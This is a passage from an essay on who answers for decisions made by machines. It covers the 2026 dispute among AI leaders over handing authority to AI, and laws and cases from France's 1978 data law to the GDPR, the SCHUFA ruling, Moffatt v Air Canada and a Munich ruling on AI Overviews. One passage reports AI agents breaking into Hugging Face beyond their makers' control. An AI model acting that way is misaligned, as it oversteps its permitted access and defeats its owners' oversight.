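In November 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies argued over much bigger decisions. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Their reasoning is based on performance. If AI has proved better than people at curing diseases or averting disasters, they think keeping it from taking charge would be unreasonable and perhaps wrong. Mills also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in February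 that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted people "to have the agency over the future".

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will. He distinguished AI governing society, which he opposes, from AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Axios stood by its report. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reported that Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

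None of these statements by Amodei, Wang or Altman refers to the IBM page, and they are more about control and agency than accountability. The page's argument is still relevant to them, because it applies however well a computer performs. Amodei's remark that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency has the same structure, with legitimacy in place of accountability.

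The distinction between governing and completing a task also affects the rival conclusion. A company can answer for a driverless car because it can recall the car and change the software. But if a superintelligent system distributed a society's resources and nobody could understand or overrule it, then by Davies's law nobody could be accountable for its decisions, even if an executive were named as responsible. The IBM rule is therefore strongest for decisions that people could no longer reverse.

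## How law has treated decisions made by machines

Legislators and judges have mostly dealt with the problem on the IBM page in two ways. They have either reserved a decision for a person, which is close to the page's own rule, or let a company use the machine and held the company responsible for the results. Nothing suggests that the page influenced them. The oldest of these laws dates from 1978, a year before the date claimed for the page and 39 years before the photograph of it appeared.

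### Decisions reserved for people

The French parliament adopted its data protection law on 21 December 1977. Article 2 of the final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), forbids judges to base a decision that assesses someone's conduct on an automated profile of that person. Officials and private firms may use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. A bank, for example, could use one to refuse a loan if it also relied on something else. Article 3 gives people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results that are used against them.

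The text became law no. 78-17 of 6 January 1978, as recorded in the *1er rapport annuel* of the CNIL, the regulator that the law created. Private firms had to declare their systems to the CNIL and name whoever had the power to decide to create them. Declaring a system did not relieve the firm of any of its responsibilities.

Other European countries later adopted similar limits. The explanatory notes to a later French bill, published by the Assemblée nationale, credit France with largely inspiring the EU's 1995 data protection directive, though the drafters had an interest in saying so. The directive included a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive and has applied since 2018, contains the right in Article 22.

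Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The 1979 page says a computer must "never" make a management decision, but Article 22 lets a machine decide alone in three situations: when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. A company relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

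The word "solely" also gives companies a reason to put a person at the end of an automated process and call the decision human. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered a version of this in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender had turned down a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When OQ asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the decisions.

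In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score is a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the score plays a determining role in whether someone gets credit. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it generally lacks the information. This is very close to what Davies calls an accountability sink. The judges avoided it by counting the score as a decision when it determines the outcome, even though the bank issues the refusal.

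The ruling still allows credit scores of this kind, but only if one of the exceptions applies. The German court still had to decide whether German law provided one, which it had already seriously doubted. Later cases will also depend on how heavily people rely on a machine's output, so a bank is in a much better position if its staff often overrule the score than if they never do.

### The Platform Work Directive

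The EU went further for people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, contains a rule very similar to the one on the IBM page. Any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm, "shall be taken by a human being". Unlike Article 22, the rule has no exception for contracts or consent, and it protects self-employed workers as well as employees.

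The directive still lets software assign jobs and set the price of each one, although these decisions can matter as much to a courier's income as a suspension. The platform has to disclose the main factors the system takes into account, explain a decision and review it if the worker asks.

The directive also does not specify how much thought the human must give to a suspension, so hurried approval remains a risk. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee and evaluate their systems, with the training and authority to override them, and may not punish those people for doing so. But the text does not expressly extend these protections to whoever decides to suspend an account. Workers get a written statement of the reasons for the decision and a contact person they can discuss it with.

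A directive binds national governments, and workers normally cannot rely on it against a private company until their country has written it into law. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to do so. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reported the next day that only four of the 27 had met the deadline. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Around ten more had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic already met parts of the directive.

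Germany's labour ministry had published no draft by late September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times's *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) write in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps. Most of them probably cannot use the rule yet.

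### Moves in the other direction

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since loosened it. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed companies to let a machine make most kinds of significant decision alone without needing one of the three exceptions. They must tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and have a human intervene if the person asks. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The Act is clearer than the GDPR about what counts as a solely automated decision. It defines one as having "no meaningful human involvement", so a token signature should not count as involvement.

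The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. It would rewrite Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. Companies could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

California legislators passed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses" bill, in September 2025. It would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers, and required a human reviewer when they relied primarily on it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October, saying its restrictions were too broad and employers would have to give notice of even innocuous tools. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, introduced a new version, SB 947, in 2026.

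In the same month that Newsom vetoed the bill to reserve dismissals for people, he signed AB 316. Under this law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

### Making the deployer answer

A Canadian tribunal had already reached a similar position without a special statute. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, people who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but did not pay the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt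 C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said the airline was "in effect" claiming that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission" and answered that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, so Air Canada was responsible for what the chatbot told customers. Many people attribute Rivers's paraphrase to Air Canada itself, including the security writer Bruce Schneier, who puts it in quotation marks in *AI and Liability* (2026).

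The decision is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Small-claims rulings like this one do not bind other courts, and Air Canada argued its case poorly, relying on contract terms it never filed. Moffatt also had to show that the airline was negligent. Rivers found that it had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won, and the customer would have borne the loss.

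A German court took a stricter view on 28 May 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, had falsely linked two publishers to scams. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, held Google directly liable because the summaries are its own content rather than search results. Google therefore could not use the protection that EU law gives to search engines and to companies hosting other people's material.

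PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) gives the court's three reasons for holding Google liable. The summaries use their own wording, they contained claims that appeared in none of the sources, and treating them as search results would have left the victims of machine-made falsehoods without any legal remedy. The third reason is an argument against leaving a responsibility gap, since nobody would have been liable if Google were not. The judges also rejected Google's argument that users should check the answers themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

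The ruling may not last, because it is an interim injunction (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, 2026) and Google said it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026).

Both cases are about false statements, but a dismissal or a refused loan raises further questions. Schneier would treat an AI agent in all these cases as the legal agent of whoever deploys it. A company has to honour a contract that an employee signs in its name, and Schneier sees no reason for a different result when software signs. If a company could disown its software's mistakes but not its employees', it would have a reason to replace the employees even if the software did the job worse.

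This approach works only if a court can find the deployer. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard that borrows from medieval English law on dogs and wild animals. They sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anybody answers for them. A city's advice chatbot is like a Pomeranian, whose owner pays for the harm it does. A system that ranks emergency patients is like a pit bull, which needs closer regulation but still has an owner. An open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and changed is like a fox, which is fairly harmless and under nobody's control.

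The hard cases are the "wolves", AI systems that are dangerous and have no owner. Farrar imagines a network of AI agents that earn money, write software and create more agents. The article's partial example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents surprised their makers, but everybody knew who owned them, and the Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November. The incident is better evidence that owners can lose control of their systems than that dangerous systems lack owners.

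### Making the machine answer

A legislature could make the "never" on the IBM page wrong, at least in law, by making the machine itself liable. In a February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons" who would have to make good any damage they caused. Parliament also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The resolution was mainly about compensating victims, not robots' rights.

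More than 150 experts in robotics, law and other fields objected to the proposal in an open letter in 2018. They thought it overrated what robots could do, and that no existing kind of legal person was a suitable model. They argued that treating a robot like a human being would give it human rights, and that the company model did not fit because a company has people who represent and direct it. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had warned in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017) that manufacturers and owners could use an electronic person to avoid liability, leaving victims to sue a machine that owned nothing. The Commission did not take up the idea, and by October 2020 the Parliament itself was calling for any new rules to start from the position that AI systems have no legal personality.

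Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI by statute. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and their laws also deny personhood to animals and parts of the natural environment. Ohio's HB 469, a bill introduced in 2025, would add a ban on AI systems serving as directors, officers or managers of a company. The ban is close to the IBM page's conclusion, but it concerns job titles, so a human manager could still sign whatever the software recommended. Courts in states with such laws cannot hold a computer liable, but a later legislature could repeal the laws, so in this legal sense the page's first sentence describes a choice people have made about computers.

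The law already holds corporations accountable, although they are not human. People can sue them and courts can fine them because they hold assets. A legislature could give an AI system assets too. Suppose a firm sets up a delivery robot as a legal person with $50,000 in assets, and the robot injures someone at a cost of $400,000. The victim collects $50,000 and bears the other $350,000, which the firm would have owed if it had been liable itself. Compulsory insurance could cover the shortfall, but the firm would presumably pay the premiums, and it could just as well insure its own liability.

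Money held in a robot's name would compensate victims but would not necessarily make the robot more careful. Fines influence a corporation because its shareholders and directors dislike losing money and can change what it does. Courts can also penalize the people who run a corporation. In the Munich case, LG München I backed its order with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach, or detention for up to six months, to be served by members of the company's management.
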